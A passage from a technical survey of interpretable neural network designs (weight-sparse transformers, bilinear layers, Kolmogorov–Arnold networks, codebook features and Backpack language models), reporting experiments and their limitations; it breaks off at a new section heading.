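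The short description took some manual editing. Layer 3 also writes to the coordinate that holds the signal, apparently to amplify what layer 2 wrote. The researchers removed layer 3 from the circuit and scaled up layer 2's output to compensate. On ordinary code, replacing layer 3's contribution with a linear function of layer 2's raised the loss by 0.0007, while zero-ablating it raised the loss by 0.004, so the contribution was mostly redundant. But they warn that rescaling nodes like this can hide superposition. The description also leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 MLP neurons.

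The six main channels in this circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could easily have traced the circuit without knowing the task. They were less certain about a third circuit, which tracks whether a variable called "current" holds a set or a string. One attention head seems to copy the variable's name to the place where the code assigns its value. When the name appears again, another head finds that place by matching the names and copies the type from it.

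The researchers chose these three tasks because their circuits looked simple. In circuits for more complex tasks, concepts are often still spread over several nodes that also do other work.

### Readable circuits that misdescribe the network

In 2026, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program repeated the main experiments on networks trained on short stories. The sparse networks had smaller circuits than a dense one on two tasks, choosing between "he" and "she" and choosing between "him" and "her". On a third task, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the sparse networks had smaller circuits. The circuits looked interpretable, but further tests showed that they could misrepresent what the full network was doing.

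The simplest test was a nonsense task. The normal task was to continue a phrase such as "when Rita smiled," with "she" if the name was female and "he" if it was male. The nonsense version changed the right answers to "when" and "is", respectively. No competent language model does this, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The nonsense task did need a larger circuit than the normal one, which took about 10 nodes.

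In the circuit for the normal task, an attention head attended equally to every token, while in the full network the same head attended strongly to the name. The circuit still got the right answer because pruning had kept only value channels that were nearly inactive on every other word, but it left out the step the network uses to find the name.

Some nodes also changed their meaning after pruning. One node detected questions in the pruned network, but in the full network its activation at the end of a sentence didn't indicate whether the sentence was a question. A label based on its activations in the pruned network would therefore be wrong for the full network.

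The most worrying test used phrases such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him". The pronoun refers to the first person, and in the phrases used for pruning, the two people always had opposite genders. Two rules therefore give the right answer:

- Match the gender of the first name.
- Choose the opposite of the second name's gender.

Only the first rule works when both people have the same gender. On same-gender phrases, the full network gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, so it can't have relied on the second rule. The researcher ran the pruning algorithm 100 times with different random seeds, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender phrases, as the second rule would.

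Normalization is part of the problem. Suppose ten nodes each add 0.1 in the direction of the right answer, and the residual stream has a size of 10. After normalization, their combined contribution is 1/10 = 0.1. If pruning keeps only one of these nodes but also shrinks the stream to a size of 1, that node's contribution is 0.1/1 = 0.1, the same as all ten had together. Freezing the normalization scale at its value in the full network prevents this, and it made the circuits much larger. It also improved the circuits' answers on same-gender phrases in one network but made them worse in a smaller one, so it isn't a complete solution.

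These results are evidence against the pruning method, but they don't show that training with sparse weights is a bad idea or that every circuit Gao and colleagues found is wrong. Their bracket circuit correctly predicted errors in the full network, which a circuit with the wrong mechanism would be less likely to do. The replication also used zero ablation, which usually gave much smaller circuits than the mean ablation that Gao and colleagues used. The researcher later suspected that mean ablation would have been more faithful, though the circuits would have needed about 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name.

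The suggested remedy is to define a good measure of faithfulness, change the pruning algorithm to find circuits that score well on it, and check whether sparse networks still have smaller circuits. The new algorithm could, for example, ablate random or adversarially chosen subsets of the supposedly irrelevant nodes.

### Fewer weights but no fewer nodes

Counting edges can also exaggerate the benefit of sparsity. If 100 nodes each connect to 100 others, they have 10,000 edges. Removing 90% of them at random leaves about 1,000, even if the network still needs every node.

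Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, found this pattern in image classifiers. He or she removed 70% or 90% of the weights from trained vision transformers, retrained them to recover accuracy, and looked for the circuit behind each of 100 image classes. Three precautions made the comparison stricter:

- The circuits had to reproduce the network's own decisions, including its mistakes.
- Normalization couldn't amplify the surviving nodes.
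- Circuits from different networks had to agree equally well with the networks they came from.

In networks pruned with the main method, the circuits contained about a third as many weights at 70% sparsity and a ninth as many at 90%, roughly what the missing weights alone would predict. Circuits in the original network used 15.0% of its 74,160 nodes on average, and those in the pruned networks used 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points more. Without the normalization precaution, the pruned circuits would have looked smaller.

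The circuits contained weights that mattered for their class. When Zhang pruned a network without retraining it, restoring the weights in a class's original circuit recovered most of the performance lost on that class. Restoring the same number of weights elsewhere helped far less.

Zhang's result doesn't contradict that of Gao and colleagues. The image classifiers were trained with dense weights and lost connections only afterwards, so training had less opportunity to adapt them to sparsity. They also kept a share of their weights at least 100 times that of the sparsest language models. The replication on short stories counted nodes rather than edges and still found smaller circuits on two tasks, but it also showed that its pruning method was unreliable. It is still unknown whether sparse training reduces the number of nodes in *faithful* circuits.

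### Explaining one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, study individual weights without choosing a task or searching for a circuit. They remove a single weight from an MLP layer and record where in a large body of text the predictions change. A language model reads the most affected passages and writes up to 100 candidate rules for when the weight matters. Each rule is a short Python function that returns true or false at every token, such as "this token is 'import' or 'from'".

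To score a rule, they remove the weight everywhere except where the rule is true, and then everywhere except where it is false. If L₀ is the normal loss, L the loss without the weight, and L_rule the loss when the weight is present only where the rule is true, then

recovery = 1 − (L_rule − L₀)/(L − L₀)

The inverse score applies the same formula to the places where the rule is false. A good rule has high recovery and a low inverse score. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring the weight only where the rule is true reduces that increase to 0.0001, recovery is 0.9. If restoring it only where the rule is false reduces the increase to 0.0008, the inverse score is 0.2. The rule's overall score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8. A weight passes if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and is true for no more than half of all tokens.

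Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested one of the sparse networks from Gao and colleagues, a sparse and a dense network that Drori had trained on short stories, and Pythia-70m, a small dense language model. They describe Drori's design as a sparse core with a dense output head, and say that it gives a better trade-off than making the whole network sparse, but they give no figures for this. The table shows the share of nonzero weights that passed:

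| Network | Text used to write the rule | New text | Reliably, across ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The last column is the most reliable, because a rule can pass on a single sample by luck. The paper's abstract gives a range of 12–31% for sparse networks, which doesn't match any column. The conference abstract, titled *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17–35% for sparse networks and 5–9% for dense ones, which match the middle column.

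The fairest comparison is between Drori's two networks, which have the same architecture and training text. The sparse one did about six times better, but the two weren't matched for loss. Single weights in dense networks also tend to have tiny effects, which makes any rule about them hard to confirm. The choice of language model changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points, though the sparse networks always did better.

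Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add that zero weights are trivially interpretable, so the great majority of parameters in sparse networks have an explanation. Including the zero weights makes this count generous. If 99% of the weights are zero and 15% of the rest pass, more than 99% of all weights are "interpretable", but 85% of the nonzero weights remain unexplained.

This method is less open to the cancellations that make pruning misleading, because it removes only one weight. It also gives more detail than a label for a whole neuron. One neuron in Drori's sparse network seems to detect verbs of speech, and the researchers examined 20 of its 86 input weights. Six matter at words such as "said" and "whispered", where they raise the neuron's activation. Three matter at words such as "thought" and "believed", where they lower it and so help the neuron distinguish speaking from thinking. Most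 of the others respond to punctuation. Some of these rules failed the test individually, including one for "would" and "could".

The rules describe when a weight matters, but not what it contributes or how it interacts with other weights. Most of them depend only on the current token, and none that the researchers saw tracked a state such as being inside an open string. This limits what the method can explain. For example, one weight in the quote circuit makes the network less likely to predict a closing quote while a string is still open. The best rule for this weight scored −0.98 using only the current token, because a quote mark alone doesn't show whether it opens or closes a string. Letting rules also use the previous eight tokens raised the best score to 0.83.

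## Layers whose functions can be read from their weights

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim had to run their networks on a large body of text to find out when a single weight matters. If researchers could work out a layer's function from its weights alone, their explanation would also cover inputs that no sample of text contains. This is very difficult with ordinary MLP layers, so researchers have proposed replacing them with bilinear layers, which use multiplication instead of an activation function, or Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which use curves instead of weights.

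### What an activation function hides

A single ReLU neuron is easy to understand, but combining neurons makes a layer difficult to understand. As long as the same neurons stay active, the layer multiplies its input by a fixed matrix and adds a constant. But a layer with 20 neurons and at least 20 inputs can have 2²⁰, or about a million, patterns of active and inactive neurons, and each pattern has its own matrix. The weights determine all of these matrices, but they don't show which ones come up in real text.

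Researchers also cannot study one feature at a time. If feature A adds 1 to a neuron's input and feature B subtracts 1, the neuron outputs 1 for A alone, 0 for B alone and 0 for both together. The effect of A depends on B, and in a real layer it can depend on many other features at once. *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024) names this dependence as one of two major obstacles. The other is the privileged basis, which prevents researchers from rewriting the layer in terms of features spread over several neurons.

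### Bilinear layers

Many current language models use gated MLPs, which compute (Wx) ⊙ σ(Vx). A bilinear layer leaves out the activation function σ:

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

As before, ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate, and another matrix then maps the result back to the residual stream. If w_a and v_a are the rows of W and V that belong to neuron a, its activation is

(w_a · x)(v_a · x) = Σ_ij w_ai v_aj x_i x_j

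The neuron's output is therefore a weighted sum of products of two inputs, and the weight of the pair (i, j) is b_aij = w_ai v_aj. These weights form a third-order tensor, a three-dimensional array with one index for the output and two for the inputs. The tensor describes the layer completely for every input.

It is also enormous. In a model with a residual stream of 512 numbers, the tensor from stream to stream has 134 million entries, although a layer with 2,048 neurons has only 3.1 million weights. Researchers therefore look at one output direction at a time, such as the direction that raises the score of a particular word. If neuron a writes an amount c_a in that direction, the layer's total output there is xᵀQx, where

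Q = Σ_a c_a w_a v_aᵀ

Since x_i x_j equals x_j x_i, one can average each entry of Q with its mirror image without changing the output. This makes Q symmetric, and a symmetric matrix has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, which are directions that the matrix only stretches or flips. The factor by which it stretches an eigenvector e_i is the eigenvalue λ_i. If the eigenvectors have length 1, the output is

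xᵀQx = Σ_i λ_i (e_i · x)²

Each eigenvector now contributes to the output independently of the others. If only a few eigenvalues are large, their eigenvectors account for most of the layer's effect on this output.

The simplest useful case is a neuron that multiplies two inputs. With w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), it computes x₁x₂, and the symmetric matrix is

| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | ½ |
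| x₂ | ½ | 0 |

Multiplying this matrix by (1, 1) gives (½, ½), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (−½, ½). These two directions are therefore eigenvectors, with eigenvalues ½ and −½, and the formula becomes

x₁x₂ = ((x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²)/4

If one input is 1 and the other is 0, the two terms are both ¼ and cancel. If both inputs are 1, the first term is 1 and the second is 0. The decomposition shows how the neuron acts as an AND gate. But the eigenvectors are the sum and the difference of the inputs, so if x₁ and x₂ each stood for a feature, neither eigenvector would match a single feature.

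### Strokes, digits and a hidden target

In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) first tried this on handwritten-digit classifiers with one bilinear layer. For each digit, they took the output direction that raises its score and turned the eigenvectors of Q back into images. Most eigenvalues were negligible. For the digit 5, the two largest positive eigenvectors detect the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two detect the lower part. Some negative eigenvectors detect shapes that a 5 lacks, such as an upward curve at the top right.

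In the earlier paper, Pearce and colleagues kept only ten eigenvectors per digit and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. Networks trained from different random starts also had similar leading eigenvectors, with cosine similarities of about 0.8 to 0.9. But the clear images depended on adding noise during training. Without it, the eigenvectors gave large weights to pixels near the border that are almost never on.

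The researchers used these eigenvectors to design an adversarial pattern without running the network. The pattern strongly activates one eigenvector for the digit 3 but not the other leading eigenvectors. Adding it to images of other digits reduced accuracy much more than adding a scrambled version did, and the network classified images as 3 more often. In a network trained without noise, a pattern confined to the border pixels also worked. The researchers predicted these mistakes from the weights, which is good evidence that the network uses these eigenvectors.

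Pearce and colleagues also took up a public challenge in which a network labels an image "true" if it resembles either a secret picture of a 1 or the negative of that picture. Others had worked out the rule from the original network, but they needed several methods, the training data and a hint. When Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same task, one eigenvector stood out, and it looked like the secret picture. But the task suits bilinear layers unusually well, because an eigenvector's contribution is squared and so responds equally to a pattern and its opposite, which is almost exactly the rule.

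### From digits to language

In a language model, the useful output directions are harder to choose. Pearce and colleagues could use the directions for single words in a one-layer transformer trained on children's stories. They looked for pairs of words that make a quotation mark likely, with an attention head supplying the earlier word. In one head, 99 of the 100 largest weights were for pairs made up of a verb such as "say" or "whisper" and then a comma or a colon. They found this without running the model on any text. The result shows what the head passes on, but not when it attends to the verb.

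Deeper models required sparse autoencoders. In a six-layer model, the researchers trained one autoencoder on the input of a bilinear layer and another on its output, then used the tensor to calculate how pairs of input features produce an output feature. One output feature is active after words such as "not" and raises the scores of positive words when the context would otherwise suggest negative ones. The weights show that it activates only when two input features are active together, one for negation and one that promotes words such as "bad". Its two largest eigenvalues are 0.62 and −0.66, much like the ±½ of the multiplication example. Either input alone activates both eigenvectors about equally, so the eigenvectors' contributions cancel.

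The researchers say they cherry-picked this circuit. They also tested how well a few eigenvectors approximate output features in general, using models of up to 335 million parameters. With two eigenvectors, most features had a correlation above 0.75 between the approximate and actual activations on tokens where the feature was active. A correlation of 0.75 accounts for only 56% of the variance, and the correlations were generally lower on other tokens.

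The result also depends on the autoencoder. Training one for 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59 but barely changed its reconstruction error. The tensor still describes exactly how the layer turns input directions into output directions. But in deep models, the researchers currently choose those directions with a tool that learns from data and has all the weaknesses of sparse autoencoders.

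Bilinear layers cost little in performance, at least in small models. Pearce and colleagues compared three versions of a six-layer transformer trained on children's stories:

| Comparison | Bilinear | Gated with ReLU | Gated with Swish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss after the same amount of data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Loss after the same training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

The version with Swish, the smooth activation function that many current models use in their gates, needed 6% less data than the bilinear version to reach the same loss. The researchers also converted TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, by gradually making its activation function linear during another 400 million tokens of training. Its final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy trained on the same text without the change.

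### Where the exact account stops

The eigendecomposition explains only one layer at a time. Explaining a second layer requires treating each of its eigenvectors as an output direction of the first layer and decomposing again, so the number of eigenvectors grows quickly with depth. A network of six bilinear layers, each 512 numbers wide, would have up to 512⁶, or about 18 quadrillion, eigenvectors behind a single output. Pearce and colleagues don't expect this method to scale to large models.

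Attention adds a softmax, which doesn't fit into the tensor because it is not a product of inputs. Normalization causes a subtler problem, because it halves the layer's inputs when other parts of the network double the size of the residual stream. Every product of two inputs then becomes four times smaller. Removing normalization would solve this, but it has the drawbacks described earlier.

Even within one layer, eigenvectors don't have to be features, because the eigenvectors for one output are always perpendicular, while features in superposition overlap. In one network, the top eigenvector for the digit 1 responded most strongly to images of 4s. A negative eigenvector presumably cancelled this response, so neither makes sense by itself. In the one-layer language model, the top eigenvector for "swim" was active both after "love to" and in passages about putting on clothes, where the next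 word might be "swimsuit".

Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, found a way to analyze several bilinear layers together without listing every eigenvector. Their algorithm uses the weights of the whole network to rank the directions in each layer by how much they contribute to the final output, and can then delete the least important ones. In a three-layer network that reads house numbers from photographs, they deleted about 70% of the dimensions without losing accuracy. They estimated that the network effectively used between 2 and 13 dimensions at each stage, compared with between 83 and 229 using an ordinary decomposition.

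About 90% of the weight in the network's first two layers went to products of an input with a constant, which are linear, so the researchers could trace the last layer's eigenvectors straight back to the pixels, where they looked like digits. The researchers warn that deeper models may have more complicated interactions across layers. At depths of one to four layers, the networks scored 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points below ReLU networks (85.4% against 87.3% at three layers), although the paper's abstract reports equal accuracy.

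There is still little other work to compare this with. The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) calls interpretability one of the least developed uses of tensors. It discusses three substantive works, including one that combines attention across heads and layers into a single tensor, but doesn't compare their results because the works analyze different objects. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) applies the bilinear idea to autoencoders.

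### Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

A Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN) makes each connection readable by turning it into a curve. The idea comes from a theorem that the mathematicians Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold proved in the 1950s. Any continuous function of n variables, each between 0 and 1, has the form

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ_q Φ_q(φ_q1(x₁) + … + φ_qn(xₙ))

where q runs from 1 to 2n + 1, and every Φ and φ is a continuous function of one variable. A function of two variables therefore needs ten inner functions and five outer ones, and the only operation that combines variables is addition.

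*KAN* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) turned this into a stackable layer. Every edge between two nodes has its own learned function of one variable, and each node adds up the outputs of its incoming edges. An ordinary MLP instead has a weight on each edge and a fixed activation function at each node. The learned functions are mainly splines, smooth curves made of short polynomial pieces, and training adjusts their coefficients.

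To get a formula from a KAN, one follows five steps:

1. Train a network that is larger than necessary, with a penalty that pushes most of the curves towards zero.
2. Delete nodes whose incoming or outgoing curves are all close to zero.
3. Match each remaining curve to a known function f, such as a sine or a logarithm, by fitting c · f(ax + b) + d.
4. Retrain the constants a, b, c and d.
5. Write out the whole network as one formula.

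A network with five hidden nodes, trained on data generated by exp(sin(πx) + y²), shrank to one hidden node. Its curves were recognizably a sine, a square and an exponential, and the final formula was correct to two decimal places.

Multiplication shows what a KAN can hide, because its nodes only add. One way to multiply x and y is to use the same identity that came out of the bilinear layer:

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4

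The first layer computes x + y and x − y with straight lines, and the second applies a parabola to each. When Liu and colleagues trained a KAN to multiply, however, it learned a different method. For positive numbers there is a third, based on logarithms:

| First hidden node, u | Second hidden node, v | Output | Calculation for x = 3, y = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + y | x − y | u²/4 − v²/4 | 6.25 − 0.25 = 6 |
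| x + y | x² + y² | u²/2 − v/2 | 12.5 − 6.5 = 6 |
| ln x + ln y | none | eᵘ | e^1.79 = 6 |

Every curve in this table is familiar, but someone who looked at them one at a time might not realize that the network multiplies. The curves also reveal little about the data, since very different sets of curves fit it equally well. *On the Rate of Convergence of Kolmogorov-Arnold Network Regression Estimators* (2025) proves that the function doesn't determine the curves, even when each curve must average zero. It guarantees unique curves, apart from shifts and rescaling, only for a single hidden node and under further conditions.

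This matters more to a scientist who wants to learn about the world than to someone reverse-engineering the network. A trained KAN uses one particular set of curves, so describing those curves describes its mechanism. But replacing them with named functions creates a second model, which may behave differently.

### Formulas for knots and electrons

In their main example from mathematics, Liu and colleagues trained a KAN on knots, which are closed loops in three-dimensional space. The KAN predicted a whole number called the signature from 17 other properties of a knot. DeepMind had earlier reached 78.0% accuracy on this task with an MLP of about 300,000 parameters. The KAN reached 81.6% with about 200, and its diagram clearly showed that only three of the properties mattered much. But another group soon reached 80% with an MLP of only 60 parameters, so the small size was not unique to KANs.

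The researchers then asked for a formula in the three important properties. The table includes the formula that mathematicians had found with the help of DeepMind's network, and counts the fitted constants in each formula:

| Source of the formula | Fitted constants | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians | 0 | 83.1% |
| KAN with no hidden nodes | 10 | 62.6% |
| KAN with one hidden node | 11 | 71.9% |
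| KAN with two hidden nodes | 22 | 84.0% |
| KAN with two hidden nodes, assuming a ratio of polynomials | 4 | 82.8% |

The most accurate formula nests exponentials inside exponentials and contains sines, tangents and arctangents. Anyone reading it would probably learn little about knots. The last formula resembles the mathematicians' one, but only because the researchers specified what form to look for. In a separate search for relations among all 18 properties, the KANs found three that mathematicians already knew, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they discovered nothing new.

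In their physics example, the task is to find where electrons in certain materials change from spreading out to staying in one place. For one model of such a material, the theoretical boundary is αE + 2λ − 2 = 0. A person noticed that the KAN's curves looked like straight lines and parabolas and restricted the possible functions to these. The KAN then produced a formula that amounts to 0.93αE + 2λ − 2.41 = 0, plus four smaller terms. Someone who didn't know the theory would have to decide which terms to drop and whether 2.41 should be 2. For a more complicated material, automatically converting the network into a formula reduced accuracy from 98.4% to 97.1% and produced complicated nested functions that look nothing like the short theoretical formula.

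### Are the curves worth their cost?

In *KAN or MLP* (2024), Yu, Yu and Wang compared KANs with MLPs that had the same number of parameters or used the same amount of arithmetic. MLPs did better on six of eight standard machine learning datasets, all eight image datasets and both audio datasets. KANs had a clear advantage only at fitting formulas, doing better on seven of eight with equal parameters. Most of that advantage disappeared with equal arithmetic, because splines take more computation.

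The KAN's remaining advantage came from its splines. When Yu and colleagues gave an MLP learned spline activation functions, it matched or beat the KAN on every formula. This removes predictive performance as a reason to choose a KAN over such an MLP, but the experiments didn't test whether KANs are easier to understand. Liu and colleagues found that KANs usually took ten times as long to train as MLPs with the same number of parameters.

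Later comparisons haven't settled the matter, even in science. According to *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025), attempts at fair comparison between networks that solve physical equations often give contradictory results, and the best type of curve depends on the equation. Bagrow and Bongard (2025) work on the step from curves to formulas in *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*. *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) aims to make this step more robust, and *Symbolic--KAN* (2026) builds symbolic structure into the network.

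The theorem offers less support than the name suggests. Its one-variable functions may not be smooth, an objection that Liu and colleagues trace partly to a 1989 paper by Girosi and Poggio. The functions can even be fractal, with new wiggles at every magnification. Nobody could recognise a formula in such a curve, and a spline with a limited number of pieces can't follow it.

Liu and colleagues reply that most functions in science are smooth and built from simpler ones, and that a deeper network may represent them with smooth curves even if two layers can't. They prove that if a smooth representation exists, the error shrinks as the splines get finer. With cubic splines, halving the length of the pieces eventually makes the error about 16 times smaller, however many variables there are. This reply is reasonable for physics formulas, but the original theorem covers only two layers, and the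 new result assumes that a smooth representation exists, which is the point in dispute. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that whether one exists for a task such as predicting text is an open question.

### A readable part and a readable whole

The review *Scientific Machine Learning with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) says that KANs are easier to interpret because they isolate each input's influence in its own one-variable functions, but this is true only of the first layer. In later layers, each function acts on a sum of earlier functions' outputs, so its shape means little until someone works out what that sum represents.

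Making a network smaller doesn't always help with this. To combine two velocities u and v as relativity requires, one computes (u + v)/(1 + uv). Liu and colleagues expected this to take five layers, but their KAN needed only two, apparently because it used the identity

(u + v)/(1 + uv) = tanh(artanh u + artanh v)

A physicist may recognise artanh u as the "rapidity" and learn something from the network, but someone else would see three smooth curves and not know why they work. Liu and colleagues themselves note that such compression can make interpretation harder.

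KANs are also readable mainly when their inputs already have names. A curve that shows how the output depends on a knot's geometry is useful because mathematicians know what the horizontal axis measures. In a transformer, the inputs would be coordinates of the residual stream, which have no names. In a model with a 512-dimensional residual stream and 2,048 hidden nodes in each MLP layer, replacing one of those layers with a KAN of the same shape would create about 2.1 million curves. Liu and colleagues expect KANs to need far fewer nodes than MLPs, but they haven't shown this for language.

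Ordinary networks already have simple parts, since a ReLU neuron is at least as simple as any of these curves, but they lack a way to combine those parts into a simpler description. Bilinear layers provide one. A researcher can add up thousands of neurons into a single matrix, rewrite it in terms of any features, and discard the small terms while knowing exactly what was lost. So far this works only for one layer at a time, or for a few layers that turn out to be nearly linear. KANs make the individual connections clearer but offer no comparable way to simplify the whole network, beyond pruning it and finding a formula short enough to understand.

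## Discrete codes, named concepts and programs

Several designs restrict what can pass through a network so that researchers can name the information inside it. In one, each layer can output only sums of vectors from a fixed list. In another, every prediction is a sum of vectors that each belong to a single word. Others use concepts with human names, or the variables of a computer program. Researchers can then list everything that could pass through and label the entries one at a time. This helps only if the entries mean something and the network can't pass other information along with them or around them.

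### Codebook features

Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, restricted the outputs of attention heads or MLP layers to sums of vectors from a learned list. They call the list a codebook and its entries codes, and usually gave each codebook 10,000 of them. If a head or layer outputs the vector a, the codebook finds the k codes with the highest cosine similarity to a and replaces a with their sum:

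a → Σ c_i, where i runs over the k codes most similar to a

Suppose the codes are (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2), and k = 1. Then (3, 1) and (5, −2) both become (2, 0), so later layers receive the same vector for both. A code is either in the sum or not, so it can't have the weak activations that made SoLU neurons hard to interpret.

The gradient with respect to a is almost always zero, as with the on/off switches used to prune sparse networks. The usual remedy is the straight-through estimator, which uses the chosen codes to make the prediction but computes gradients as if the codebook had passed a along unchanged. Among the codes, only the chosen ones receive a gradient.

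Tamkin and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models to minimize the prediction loss plus the squared distance between a and the codebook's output. Without the distance term, the codes could keep growing and make training unstable, because cosine similarity ignores length. This term adjusts only the codes, because letting it change a as well damaged the model's abilities.

The table shows the loss on Wikipedia articles for a model with 410 million parameters:

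| Version | Loss |
|---|---|
| No codebooks | 2.41 |
| Codebooks on attention heads, k = 64 | 2.55 |
| Codebooks on attention heads, k = 8 | 2.74 |
| Codebooks on MLP layers, k = 100 | 3.03 |
| Codebooks on MLP layers, output split into 16 parts, k = 64 for each | 2.57 |
| Ordinary model with 160 million parameters | 2.72 |

The researchers mainly interpreted the version with k = 8 on the attention heads. This version predicts text about as well as an ordinary model less than half its size. The 410-million-parameter model also generates text at most half as fast with codebooks as without them.

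A choice of eight codes from 10,000 can carry at most 91 bits. Tamkin and colleagues compare this with the 4,096 bits in a vector of 1,024 numbers stored at 4 bits each. But each codebook handles only one attention head, which outputs 64 numbers, or 256 bits at the same precision, so the restriction is less extreme than the comparison suggests. In this version, the MLP layers still write unrestricted vectors to the residual stream, so the active codes don't account for everything the model passes on.

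### Codes for known states

Tamkin and colleagues checked whether codes match features by using a task with a known answer. An imaginary machine has 100 states, numbered 00 to 99, and moves at random from each state to one of ten permitted successors. A small transformer reads the numbers digit by digit and predicts the next digit. It can benefit from tracking the 100 states and the 686 possible combinations of a state and the digit after it, but it has only 128 neurons per MLP layer.

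Many codes were specific to one state. On average, 97.1% of such a code's activations were on that state, compared with 70.5% for the best neuron at the same rate of detection. The researchers then replaced the codes for one state in the MLP layers with the codes for another. The model's predictions shifted almost entirely to those for the other state, which is good evidence that the model uses these codes to track the state.

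However, they did this analysis on the version with one code per codebook in both the attention and MLP layers, which was by far the worst at the task. Only 64% of the transitions it generated were permitted, compared with 97% for the ordinary model. Using 128 codes at a time raised this to 96%, but then someone would have to interpret sums of 128 codes. Even in the simpler version, later layers often used the same code for several states that led to similar predictions.

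In the language models, Tamkin and colleagues looked for codes that were active on more than half the tokens of a passage and seemed to match its topic. They switched these codes on at every token while the model generated text. Switching on eight dragon codes raised the share of children's stories that mentioned dragons from 2.5% to 65%. In the Wikipedia model, adding one football code in each relevant codebook raised the share of texts about football from 7.5% to 47.5%. Replacing all the active codes in those codebooks raised it to 95%.

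The test counted words, so a text containing "league" or "trophy" qualified as football. The test shows that the codes influence vocabulary, but a text could pass without making sense, and the researchers say the steered stories were often incoherent.

Codes can also be harder to label than these examples suggest. One code that seemed to represent fighting was active on "the" near "quarrel" rather than on "quarrel" itself, perhaps because the model stores information on nearby words and retrieves it later. Codes detected simple text patterns, such as years beginning with 2, with over 30% higher average precision than the best neurons. But the researchers chose codes that already looked interpretable and wrote the patterns to fit them, so the comparison favoured the codes.

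### Backpacks and the senses of words

Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, put the readable part of the model in its vocabulary. Each word has 16 "sense vectors" that are the same wherever the word occurs. To predict what comes after position i, the model adds up the sense vectors of all the words so far:

o_i = Σ_j Σ_ℓ α_ℓij C(x_j)_ℓ

Here C(x_j)_ℓ is sense vector number ℓ of the word at position j. The weights α_ℓij are never negative, and an ordinary transformer computes them from the text. The score of a possible next word w is the dot product of o_i with that word's unembedding vector e_w:

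score(w) = Σ_j Σ_ℓ α_ℓij (e_w · C(x_j)_ℓ)

The part in brackets doesn't depend on context, so researchers can list the words that each sense promotes. One sense of "science" promotes "fiction", another "replication" and another "settled". The senses mostly indicate which words may follow, rather than dictionary meanings.

The formula also shows why edits are predictable. If we add a vector Δ to one sense of a word that occurs once in the text, the score of w changes by α(e_w · Δ), where only α depends on the context. The transformer that computes α doesn't take the sense vectors as input, so the edit can't change the weights for a given text.

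For example, suppose one sense of "nurse" adds 3 to the score of "she" and 1 to the score of "he" when its weight is 1. At a weight of 0.5, it adds 1 more to "she" than to "he", which multiplies the odds of "she" over "he" by 2.7. At a weight of 0.1, it multiplies them by 1.2. Deleting this sense can therefore only make "she" less likely relative to "he", whatever the rest of the text is.

Hewitt and colleagues found that sense number 10 does something like this for many professions. They used prompts such as "My CEO said that" and measured how many times more likely the favoured pronoun was than the other. Deleting sense 10 from the profession word lowered the average ratio from 4.34 to 2.88, and removing whatever fraction of it worked best for each profession lowered the ratio to 2.16. Removing a gender direction from the word embeddings of an ordinary transformer lowered its ratio only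 from 7.02 to 6.72. The prompts were very simple, though, and other ways of editing the transformer might have worked better.

In another edit, the researchers replaced the part of each "MacBook" sense that pointed towards "Apple" with one pointing towards "HP". The model then associated the MacBook with HP, but the researchers show only a few samples.

The largest Backpack has 170 million parameters, of which 124 million belong to the transformer that computes the weights. It predicted web text as well as an ordinary transformer with 124 million parameters, so the sense vectors required about 37% more parameters for the same loss. It did better on a test that requires remembering earlier parts of a passage (37.5% against 34.9%) and worse on a grammar test (76.3% against 81.9%). Hewitt and colleagues did not train larger versions. They warn that fragments of words are hard to interpret, which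 could be a problem in languages with more complex word forms than English. *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models* (2023) applies the design to Chinese characters.

The weights are as hard to explain as any other output of a transformer. We can see exactly how much each sense contributed to a prediction, but not why the transformer gave it that weight. Combinations of senses can also mislead someone who relies on their labels:

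| | "red" | "blue" | "wine" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense A | +3 | −3 | +2 |
| Sense B | −3 | +3 | +2 |
| A and B together | 0 | 0 | +4 |

We would probably label these senses "red" and "blue", but together they predict "wine". Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that a complex enough transformer could use the sense vectors as building blocks for arbitrary outputs. They doubt that any architecture is inherently interpretable, and they do not claim that Backpacks are.

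### Concepts with names chosen in advance

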